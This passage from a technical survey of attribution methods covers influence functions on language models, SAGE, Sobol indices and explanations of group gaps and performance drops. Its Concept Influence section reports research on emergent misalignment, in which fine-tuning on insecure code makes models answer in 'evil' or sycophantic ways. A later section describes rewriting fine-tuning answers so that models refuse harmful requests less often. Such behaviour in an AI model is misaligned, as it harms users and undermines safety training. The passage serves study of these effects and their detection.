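Nearly all these methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. For the set of three, the estimate depends on which scores one adds. The true effect of removing A alone is 0, and that of removing A and B together is 0.6.

| Score | A | B | Predicted cost of removing A | Predicted cost of removing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
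| Datamodel, examples included with probability 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Datamodel, probability 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Datamodel, probability 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Data Shapley | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

No pair of scores can match the effect of every removal, since A and B would each need a score of 0 and their scores would need to sum to 0.6. Adding leave-one-out effects can also overestimate the joint effect. If two examples help only in combination, removing either one causes the full drop of 0.6, and so does removing both, but the leave-one-out effects add up to a drop of 1.2.

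Effects do not add up even without such special relationships. If a constant is fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 1 raises it by 1, and removing the 2 raises it by 0.67. Removing both raises it by 2.5 rather than the sum, 1.67, because each removal gives the remaining numbers more weight. The influence function predicts 1.25, half of the true change. This error would not lower the LDS, because halving every prediction leaves their order unchanged.

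Ilyas and colleagues tested how well datamodels predict the effect of removing groups of training images. For each of many test images, they removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen in five ways, such as by similarity to the test image or by datamodel weight. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images, which is strong for a method that just adds up the weights of individual images. But the groups varied greatly in size and included the images with the most positive and most negative weights, so the effects covered a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The predicted order is probably less reliable among groups of similar size and effect. If the group of interest is already known, retraining a few times without it measures its effect directly and takes far less computation than fitting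 a datamodel.

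## Whether influence scores find the responsible data in language models

Someone who asks which documents are responsible for a language model's answer may want the documents that changed the answer or the documents that contain the fact it states. These can be quite different. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and 500 training documents state this fact. Removing any one of them probably changes nothing. But the model may have learned to complete such sentences with a city from a list of capitals that omits Poland. An influence score estimates how much a document changed the answer, so ranking that list above a document that states the fact could be correct.

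Grosse and colleagues (2023) first applied influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature and read the highest-scoring training sequences. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, these sequences seemed to share surface features with the query rather than its meaning, although larger models gave more abstract matches.

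### Finding documents that state a fact

Later studies tested whether high-scoring documents state the fact in the query. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar, an influence method that compresses each gradient, corrects it for curvature and rescales it to a fixed length. TrackStar found fewer documents that state the fact than BM25 did. BM25 is a keyword search from the 1990s that scores documents by the query words they contain and uses no information about the model. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) had already found that BM25 beat TracIn at this task, even for facts that a model had learned only when the researchers fine-tuned it.

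*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of training documents on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show a procedure for solving that kind of problem.

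The usual reply is that influencing an answer is different from stating the fact, so these results don't show that the scores are wrong. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument on the grounds that attribution is meant to find causes rather than similar wording. The reply is fair, but if it is right, documents with high influence scores should at least change the answer more than documents found by keyword search.

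Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts (230 million tokens) and on books from Project Gutenberg (2 million tokens), and had them write sentences. For each sentence, they trained the model for one more step on the passages a method ranked highest, and recorded how much the sentence's probability changed, in percent. In the table, Gecko picks passages by the similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and DABGO is their own method.

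| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top passage | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

The reply does not defend TrackStar here, because TrackStar's passages changed the output little more than random ones did, and the keyword search did far better. But Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar's curvature correction that depends on the queries, which may have weakened the method. Their measure also ignores direction, so a passage that makes the sentence less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

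DABGO works backwards from the generated text:

1. It makes two copies of the model, trains one on the text for ten steps, and makes the other unlearn it by taking ten steps in the opposite direction.
2. It calculates the loss of every training passage under both copies.
3. It ranks the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

A passage with a loss of 2.6 under the first copy and 3.5 under the second has a score of 0.9. An unrelated passage with losses of 2.98 and 3.01 has a score of 0.03.

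Working backwards makes sense because the influence formula gives the same result when the query and the training example are swapped. For small steps, DABGO is therefore close to an influence function that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, but it takes less computation because it needs each passage's loss instead of its gradient.

The test may favour DABGO, since both the test and the method take gradient steps and measure how the probabilities change. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, and removing those chosen by DABGO raised the loss most. The retraining is better evidence, but it covers only four generated sentences.

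### A controlled test

To judge whether a method finds the right data, it helps to know where the model learned something. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this by controlling the training data:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed the sentences that contained it from a copy of the corpus.
2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, both from scratch.
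3. They kept the test queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. For each of these queries, they scored about five million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

They trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, plus one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia for the tests on facts. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by the influence contrast,

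$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-),$$

which is the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. Suppose a training sentence about a boy scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while a sentence containing "himself" scores 0.20 and 0.05. An ordinary ranking puts the sentence about a boy first. The contrast is 0.01 for that sentence and 0.15 for the other, so the order reverses.

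The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Pattern (correct example) | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Top ten with the pattern: GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
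| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question words ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every pattern. BM25 scored 100% for reflexives, about the same as K-FAC for question words, and lower than K-FAC for the other two patterns. Its perfect score means little, because Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive words, and BM25, a keyword search run on the contrast, looks for the same words. The figures for question words are rough because, in a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter selected had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it.

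The contrast requires a matching incorrect sentence, which someone tracing a real output usually doesn't have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers, question words and facts, but clearly worse results for reflexives and negative polarity.

### Facts are harder

For facts, TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. Of TrackStar's top-ten sentences, 35% mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, for the openly licensed corpus and 26% did for Wikipedia. These shares are far above chance, since sentences about any one fact are a tiny part of the pool, but most of the top ten still did not mention both entities.

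BM25, a keyword search, did worse than the influence methods on facts, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. This is because the query contrasted a correct sentence with an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 matched only on "France" and could not rank sentences that also mention Paris higher. BM25 improved substantially when the query was only the correct sentence.

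We can also be less sure that the removed sentences had taught the model these facts. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. Among the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, filtering lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%. There were 261 facts that only the full model knew and 158 that only the filtered model knew. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can help because removing "Warsaw" also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Chance may also explain some of the changes, because the two models were trained on their data in different orders and there was only one pair per corpus. If so, some of the 261 facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and even a perfect method might not have identified those sentences.

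### What the other influential sentences had in common

Most of the high-scoring sentences that lacked the query's grammatical pattern were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". For queries about negative polarity, they included sentences with only a negation or only a word such as "anymore". Even the sentences that had the pattern mostly matched the query's wording. For reflexives, 96% of these sentences contained the same pronoun as the query.

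Of the ten Wikipedia texts that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact, 19% contained both entities and 66% contained only one. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Between 4% and 9% expressed the same relation with a different answer, for example by calling another city a capital.

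Some of these sentences may have influenced the model even though they lack the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The experiment can't confirm this, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences with the pattern as a group but never removed the high-scoring sentences without it. So the 70% of choices for reflexives that lacked the pattern weren't necessarily wrong, but a reader still can't assume that a high-scoring document contains what they are looking for.

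### Concept Influence

Part of the problem may be that the scores target the loss on a text, which depends on all its words, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's answer that encourages violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

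Concept Influence replaces the loss with the strength of a trait inside the model. The user supplies a direction $v$ in the activations that represents the trait, for instance from a linear probe. With $a_\ell(x)$ for the activations in layer $\ell$ on query $x$, the score is

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\bigl(v\cdot a_\ell(x)\bigr)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means that giving the training example more weight would strengthen the trait on that query. For the answer about revenge, Concept Influence pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

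Kowal and colleagues also derive two approximations that need no gradients. Projection Difference runs the model on the training answer and on the answer the model would have given, and measures how much further the training answer goes in the direction $v$. Vector Filter measures only the training answer. Suppose one training answer has a value of 3 along $v$ and the model's own answer has 2.5, while a second training answer has 2 and the model's own answer has 0. Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher. Projection Difference ranks the second higher, with a score of 2 against 0.5, because the model already behaves much like the first.

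They tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in other contexts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. A separate language model rated how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the "evil" ratings. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole set. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 out of 100 with all the data and about ten times higher with only those examples. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, though they claim only comparable performance in the abstract. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the bad data consisted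 of mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like the "evil" answers in the test.

For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference took 142, and the two gradient methods took about 1,160 each, not counting the curvature estimate. Vector Filter also did best on a real collection of conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67, and its "evil" rating was 0.8. The difference in ratings may come partly from using less data, because the ratings generally rose with the amount of training.

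### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Deletion worked less well when the behaviour was not concentrated in deliberately bad data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that lead a model to abstain from unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then either deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept each question but replaced its answer, and retrained four models with the order of the data fixed.

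An influence function directly predicts the effect of deleting training data or giving it extra weight, but neither intervention had a reliable effect. The results were unstable, no better than leaving the data unchanged, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't help.

Rewriting the selected answers had much larger effects. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues replaced those answers with refusals.

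| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Using the scores to choose which examples to rewrite helped, since rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect. In tests on OLMo2-1B, influence functions also worked better for this than TRAK, plain gradient products or a probe for unanswerable questions. Precision fell somewhat, because the models also abstained more often on questions they could have answered.

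This result does not show that the selected examples caused the original behaviour. One of the "encouraging" examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer was already a refusal. Rewriting such examples adds new demonstrations of abstention at points in the data where the model seems to respond strongly to them. If the original answers had caused the behaviour, deleting them should have had a clearer effect.

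The pattern was similar on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. OLMo2-7B originally scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered its score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the "encouraging" examples so that they complied with requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random ones. But on another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much, to 0.346, compared with 0.334 for the "encouraging" ones.

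Deletion probably gave different results because the datasets differed. Kowal and colleagues had made half of each dataset bad, so deleting enough high-scoring examples could remove most of the cause. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of a general dataset, and the model may have learned much the same behaviour from the rest.

### Whether the methods agree

If several methods chose the same documents, that would be some reason to trust them. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five kinds of data. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, text embeddings or shared words. Scores agreed moderately among methods that used the same kind of information, but agreement between kinds was low, and this pattern was stable across models. On most of their datasets,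 Kowal and colleagues found only moderate correlations, from 0.37 to 0.45, between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Gradient similarity and influence functions did well, even though the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. They interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents, which seems too generous because they fitted a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks the documents in reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor. If two methods agree on some queries and reverse each other on others, the positive and negative correlations cancel while the predictions stay accurate.

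Low agreement between methods means that the choice of method can largely determine which documents appear responsible. It doesn't show which method is wrong, and a keyword search and an influence function are not meant to measure the same thing.

### Which uses the evidence supports

Keyword search is a better first step than influence scores for finding a document that states a fact, and it takes far less computation. Influence scores are more useful for finding data behind a broad trait, especially when a recognisable part of the fine-tuning data is bad. They can also suggest which fine-tuning answers to rewrite. In both cases, the developer can catch a wrong score by retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes, though this takes some computing time.

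Using influence scores to pay or blame a single document's author is much harder to justify. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. Nobody can routinely retrain a large language model to check one document's effect, and a different attribution method might well have identified someone else.

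## Explaining overall performance, group gaps and performance drops

A hospital that uses a diagnostic model may want to know which measurements make it accurate across all patients, why it is less accurate for some of them, or why it got worse after a year in use. For such questions, the target quantity has to be an average over a population. The usual choice is the expected loss,

$$R(f)=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr],$$

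where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Averaging the loss over a test set gives an estimate of it.

Averaging ordinary attributions does not explain a model's overall performance. The Shapley values for a prediction add up to its difference from the average prediction, so their total averages to zero over the whole population. Averaging their absolute values avoids this cancellation but measures only how far a feature moves the predictions, and that movement may make them worse.

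### Three measures of importance

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests, shuffles one feature's values among the test examples and records how much the average loss rises:

$$\text{PFI}_i=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f(\tilde X_i,X_{-i}),Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde X_i$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-i}$ stands for all the others.

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the predictions and ignore the true answers. Each feature has two:

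$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that feature $i$ explains by itself. The total index $T_i$ is the share that remains, on average, when every other feature is known. If a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, knowing one feature leaves all the variance on average, so both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1.

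SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Its value function is the reduction in expected loss when the model knows the features in $S$:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],\qquad f_S(x_S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

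When no features are known, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. The importance of feature $i$ is its Shapley value $\phi_i(v_f)$, so the scores add up to the model's total reduction in loss compared with the average prediction.

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and the outcome is $2X_1$. A model predicts $2x_1+x_2$, so it wrongly uses $X_2$. Its squared error is 4 with no features known, 0 with only $X_1$, 5 with only $X_2$ and 1 with both.

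| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol index (first-order and total) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 |
| SAGE | 4 | −1 |

$X_2$ gets a positive Sobol index because changing it changes the predictions. Its permutation importance is zero because shuffled values of $X_2$ give the same average loss as the true ones. Only SAGE gives it a negative score, which correctly reflects that the model would be more accurate if its predictions did not depend on $X_2$. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the loss by 8, twice its SAGE value, because shuffling removes the information in $X_1$ and also gives the model misleading values.

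The measures are more similar for a good model. Covert and colleagues show that if the loss is squared error and the model always predicts the true mean, the SAGE values equal the Shapley values of the explained variance. When the features are independent, each feature's value lies between its two Sobol indices, provided the indices are not divided by the total variance.

Importance measures can also disagree because of interactions. In *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) simulated the outcome $X_1+X_2+X_3+X_1X_2$ plus noise, with independent features. Shuffling either $X_1$ or $X_2$ destroys their interaction, so permutation importance counts it in full for both features. Each scored about twice as high as $X_3$, compared with about 1.5 times as high under a Shapley version, which splits the interaction between them. Permutation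 scores therefore cannot be read as shares of a model's performance.

A feature's average importance can also be wrong for everyone in the population. In another simulation by Casalicchio and colleagues, $X_1$ had a strong effect only when $X_3$ was 0, and $X_2$ only when $X_3$ was 1. The permutation importance of $X_2$ was 76.8 over all inputs, but 1.4 where $X_3$ was 0 and 151.5 where it was 1. Permutation importance is an average over individual examples, so one can recompute it for any subgroup without running the model again.

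### Computing SAGE

SAGE estimates these values by sampling:

1. Draw a test example and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the average prediction and calculate its loss on the example.
3. Reveal the next feature. Fill in the features that are still hidden with many random draws, average the model's predictions, and calculate the loss of that average.
4. Credit the fall in loss to the feature just revealed, and go back to step 3 until all the features are known.
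5. Repeat with new examples and orders, and average each feature's credits.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so the program can report confidence intervals as it runs. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction of the range of the scores, such as 1%.

In theory, step 3 should draw the hidden features from their distribution given the known ones, but Covert and colleagues draw them independently in practice.

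Earlier work applied Shapley values to the loss on a single example, a method known as LossSHAP. Its value function is the one above without the averages, $\ell(f_\varnothing,y)-\ell(f_S(x_S),y)$. A feature's SAGE value equals the average of its LossSHAP values over the population. In the coin example, $X_2$ has a LossSHAP value of +1 when the two coins match and −3 when they differ. The average is −1, so $X_2$ harms the model overall, even though it helps on half of the inputs.

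When only the average is needed, SAGE is a better choice than averaging LossSHAP explanations. LossSHAP needs an accurate explanation of every example, whereas SAGE can use rough ones because their errors cancel out in the average. Covert and colleagues found that averaging LossSHAP explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as SAGE.

If a classifier predicts the true probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, $v_f(S)$ is the mutual information between the known features and the outcome. This mutual information is the population average of the information gain used earlier to explain entropy.

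### How well SAGE performs

Covert and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how useful a set of features is. For each of five datasets, they drew 1,500 to 5,000 random subsets of the features, trained a new model on each subset, and correlated the model's performance with the sum of the scores for the features in that subset.

| Method | Bank marketing | Bike hire | Credit | Breast cancer genes | MNIST |
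|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| One model per feature | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE's lead over permutation importance is never more than 0.003, which is little reason to prefer it. The test is also fairly easy because the subsets ranged from nearly empty to nearly full. Larger subsets have higher total scores and better models, so almost any set of positive scores would do well. The researchers also retrained models on only the top-ranked MNIST pixels, and this comparison distinguished the methods better. SAGE was best at finding important pixels, but scoring each pixel with its own small model was best at finding unimportant ones.

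SAGE can also help find corrupted features. If somebody reverses the coding of $X_1$ in the coin example, so that +1 becomes −1, the model's loss rises from 1 to 17. The SAGE value of $X_1$ falls from 4 to −12, which accounts for the whole rise, and the value of $X_2$ stays at −1.

Covert and colleagues tried this on the bank marketing data. They made three faulty test sets, one with the month shifted by one and two with call length converted from minutes to seconds or hours. The altered feature's SAGE value was clearly lower than on clean data in all three. The results are promising, but they knew which single feature was wrong and gave no detection rate. The method also needs the true outcomes. A feature's value would also fall if it were coded correctly but had stopped predicting the outcome, so a drop is a reason to inspect the feature but does not establish an error.

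### Two identical features

The measures treat shared information differently, as a duplicated feature shows. Suppose $X_2$ now always equals $X_1$, and the outcome is still $2X_1$. One model predicts $x_1+x_2$ and another predicts $2x_1$. Both are correct, and therefore agree, on every input that can occur. Each cell gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

| Measure | Model $x_1+x_2$ | Model $2x_1$ |
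|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2, 2 | 8, 0 |
| Rise in loss after retraining without the feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| SAGE, hidden features drawn given the known ones | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| SAGE, hidden features drawn independently | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |

Retraining makes both copies of a feature look worthless, as it does with duplicated training examples. The total Sobol index does the same, while the first-order index gives each copy full credit. The usual theory of Sobol indices assumes that features are independent. When they aren't, the indices no longer divide the total variance into shares.

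The values from both versions of SAGE add up to 4, the loss that the features remove. The versions divide this total differently for the model $2x_1$ because, as with the entropy shares, only independent draws show which feature the model uses. Someone deciding which measurement to stop collecting must also consider the joint effect of dropping both features.

### Explaining an ensemble or averaging its explanations

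Equally accurate models can rank features differently, so researchers often train several models and average the importance scores. They can instead average the predictions and explain the resulting ensemble. The two methods usually give different results because a loss such as squared error is not linear in the prediction.

For example, suppose the coins are independent again and the outcome is $2X_1$. One model predicts $2x_1+x_2$ and another predicts $2x_1-x_2$. The SAGE value of $X_2$ is −1 in each model, so its averaged score is −1. The ensemble predicts $2x_1$, which is always right, and its score for $X_2$ is 0. The −1 is correct for both models, but 0 describes the data better, because $X_2$ is unrelated to the outcome.

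Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, analysed this choice mathematically. They take the true importance $\psi_*$ to be the score that the best possible model would give. For the measure that retrains without the feature, known as LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out), the error of an estimated score is

$$\psi-\psi_*\approx\mathcal E^{-i}-\mathcal E,$$

plus sampling noise. $\mathcal E$ is the excess risk, which is how far the model's expected loss lies above the lowest possible, and $\mathcal E^{-i}$ is the same for the model trained without feature $i$. Averaging the scores of many models reduces the noise but leaves the excess risk of a typical model in the result. An ensemble has a lower excess risk to begin with.

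With squared error and $B$ models whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, explaining the ensemble multiplies the error of the averaged scores by

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}.$$

For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The derivation assumes that the models' systematic errors cancel between the versions with and without the feature, so it covers only the errors that vary between training runs.

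In simulations with neural networks and random forests on 20 features, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE scores than averaging the individual models' scores, and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. Paillard and colleagues found that averaging sometimes reduced the variance of the scores more, but its bias outweighed this benefit. The choice made a negligible difference for a version of permutation importance that respects the dependence between features. This measure uses the same model before and after permuting a feature, so most of the model's error cancels. The choice also makes no difference for $X_2$ in the coin example, where its permutation importance is 0 in both models and in the ensemble.

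They also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from blood proteins. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical member. IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with a known link to insulin and fat mass, had clearly positive scores in the ensemble, but their averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero. The ensemble's result is biologically plausible, but the simulations are better evidence because nobody knows the true importances of the proteins.

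The recommendation is sound for scientists who use models to learn about the data. It does not apply to an auditor whose client has deployed one particular model, because the ensemble is a different model. In the example, the ensemble also hides that its two members rely on $X_2$ in opposite ways, which someone asking about epistemic uncertainty would want to know.

### Gaps between groups

A lender may find that its model gives group A higher credit scores than group B. Ordinary attributions can divide this gap among the features. For every applicant, the Shapley values add up to the score minus the average score. Averaging within each group and subtracting cancels the average score, which leaves

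$$\mathbb E[f(X)\mid A]-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid B]=\sum_i\Bigl(\mathbb E[\phi_i(X)\mid A]-\mathbb E[\phi_i(X)\mid B]\Bigr).$$

Suppose the score is 40, plus half of the applicant's income in thousands, minus 10 for every missed payment. Group A averages 60,000 in income and 0.5 missed payments, and group B averages 44,000 and 0.9. The average scores are 65 and 53. Income accounts for 8 points of the 12-point gap, and missed payments account for the other 4.

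Both groups need the same reference point. If an analyst compares each applicant with the average of their own group, the attributions total zero on average within each group, and the explanation no longer shows the gap.

The 8-point attribution to income shows the lender where the gap enters the model, but not why incomes differ. Group B may do more part-time work, employers may pay its members less for the same work, or the records may leave out cash earnings. The attribution would be 8 points in each case, but the remedy would differ.

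Which features get credit for the gap also depends on how the method removes features. Covert and colleagues point out that when hidden features are drawn independently, a sensitive attribute such as race can get an importance of zero even if the model relies on postcode, which is correlated with race. Drawing postcode conditional on race would move some of the credit to race, although the model and the gap are the same.

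A gap also does not show that the model is unjust. If members of group B repay less often, by as much as the scores predict, the scores are accurate, and whether a lender may act on them is a legal and moral question. If they repay as often as the other group, the model is making an error that harms them. Telling these cases apart requires the repayment records, which are not used in attributing a score. A gap of zero does not show that the model is fair either, because a group could lose 8 points for wrongly recorded payments and gain 8 for income.

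Averaging LossSHAP values within a group gives attributions that add up to the reduction in that group's loss from the average prediction, not to the gap in accuracy between groups. The average prediction may suit one group much better than the other. Suppose it has a loss of 4 for group A and 9 for group B, and the model reduces these to 1 and 3. The attributions total 3 for A and 6 for B. The features reduce B's loss by twice as much, but B's loss is still 2 higher than A's because it started 5 higher. Reporting only the feature attributions would omit this initial difference.

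### Dividing a drop after deployment

A model may do worse in a new place or a later year because the population has changed (covariate shift, a change in $p(x)$) or because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed (outcome shift, a change in $p(y\mid x)$). Covariate shift calls for more data on the kinds of people who have become common. After an outcome shift, some of what the model learned is no longer true.

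Suppose a model is right for 95% of people in group A and 70% in group B. At first, group A makes up 80% of the population and group B 20%, so overall accuracy is 90%. Later, each group makes up half the population and accuracy in group B falls to 60%, which lowers overall accuracy to 77.5%.

| What has changed | Overall accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0 |
| Only the mix of groups | 82.5% | 7.5 |
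| Only accuracy in the second group | 88% | 2 |
| Both | 77.5% | 12.5 |

The two separate drops add up to only 9.5 points. The other 3 come from the two changes happening together, since the fall in accuracy now affects an extra 30% of the population. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 7.5 points and accuracy for 5.0. If accuracy changes first, the mix accounts for 10.5 points and accuracy for 2.0. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 9.0 points to the mix and 3.5 to accuracy.

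The 9.0 points are not evidence that the model serves anyone worse than before, even though the mix of patients matters most for the hospital's overall error rate. The model serves the first group as well as it ever did, and patients in the second group are worse off only because its accuracy for them fell to 60%.

Shares can also be negative, so a small overall change may combine two large changes that partly cancel out. If accuracy in the second group had risen to 80%, overall accuracy would have dropped by 2.5 points, with 6.0 points lost from the change in mix and 3.5 gained from changes in accuracy within groups.

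### Using a causal graph

Splitting a drop into two parts gives little guidance when a model has dozens of inputs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide it more finely with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph breaks the joint distribution of all the variables into one piece, or mechanism, for each variable given its direct causes:

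$$p(v)=\prod_i p(v_i\mid\text{direct causes of }v_i).$$

The mechanisms are the players in the Shapley calculation. The value of a set $C$ is how much the expected loss would change if only the mechanisms in $C$ took their new form.

Nobody has data from such a half-changed world, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the old data:

$$v(C)=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\Bigl[\ell\prod_{d\in C}w_d\Bigr]-\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[\ell],$$

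where $w_d$ is how much more probable the example is under the new mechanism $d$ than under the old one. In the example with two groups, changing only the mix gives each person in the second group a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted accuracy is 82.5%, as in the table.

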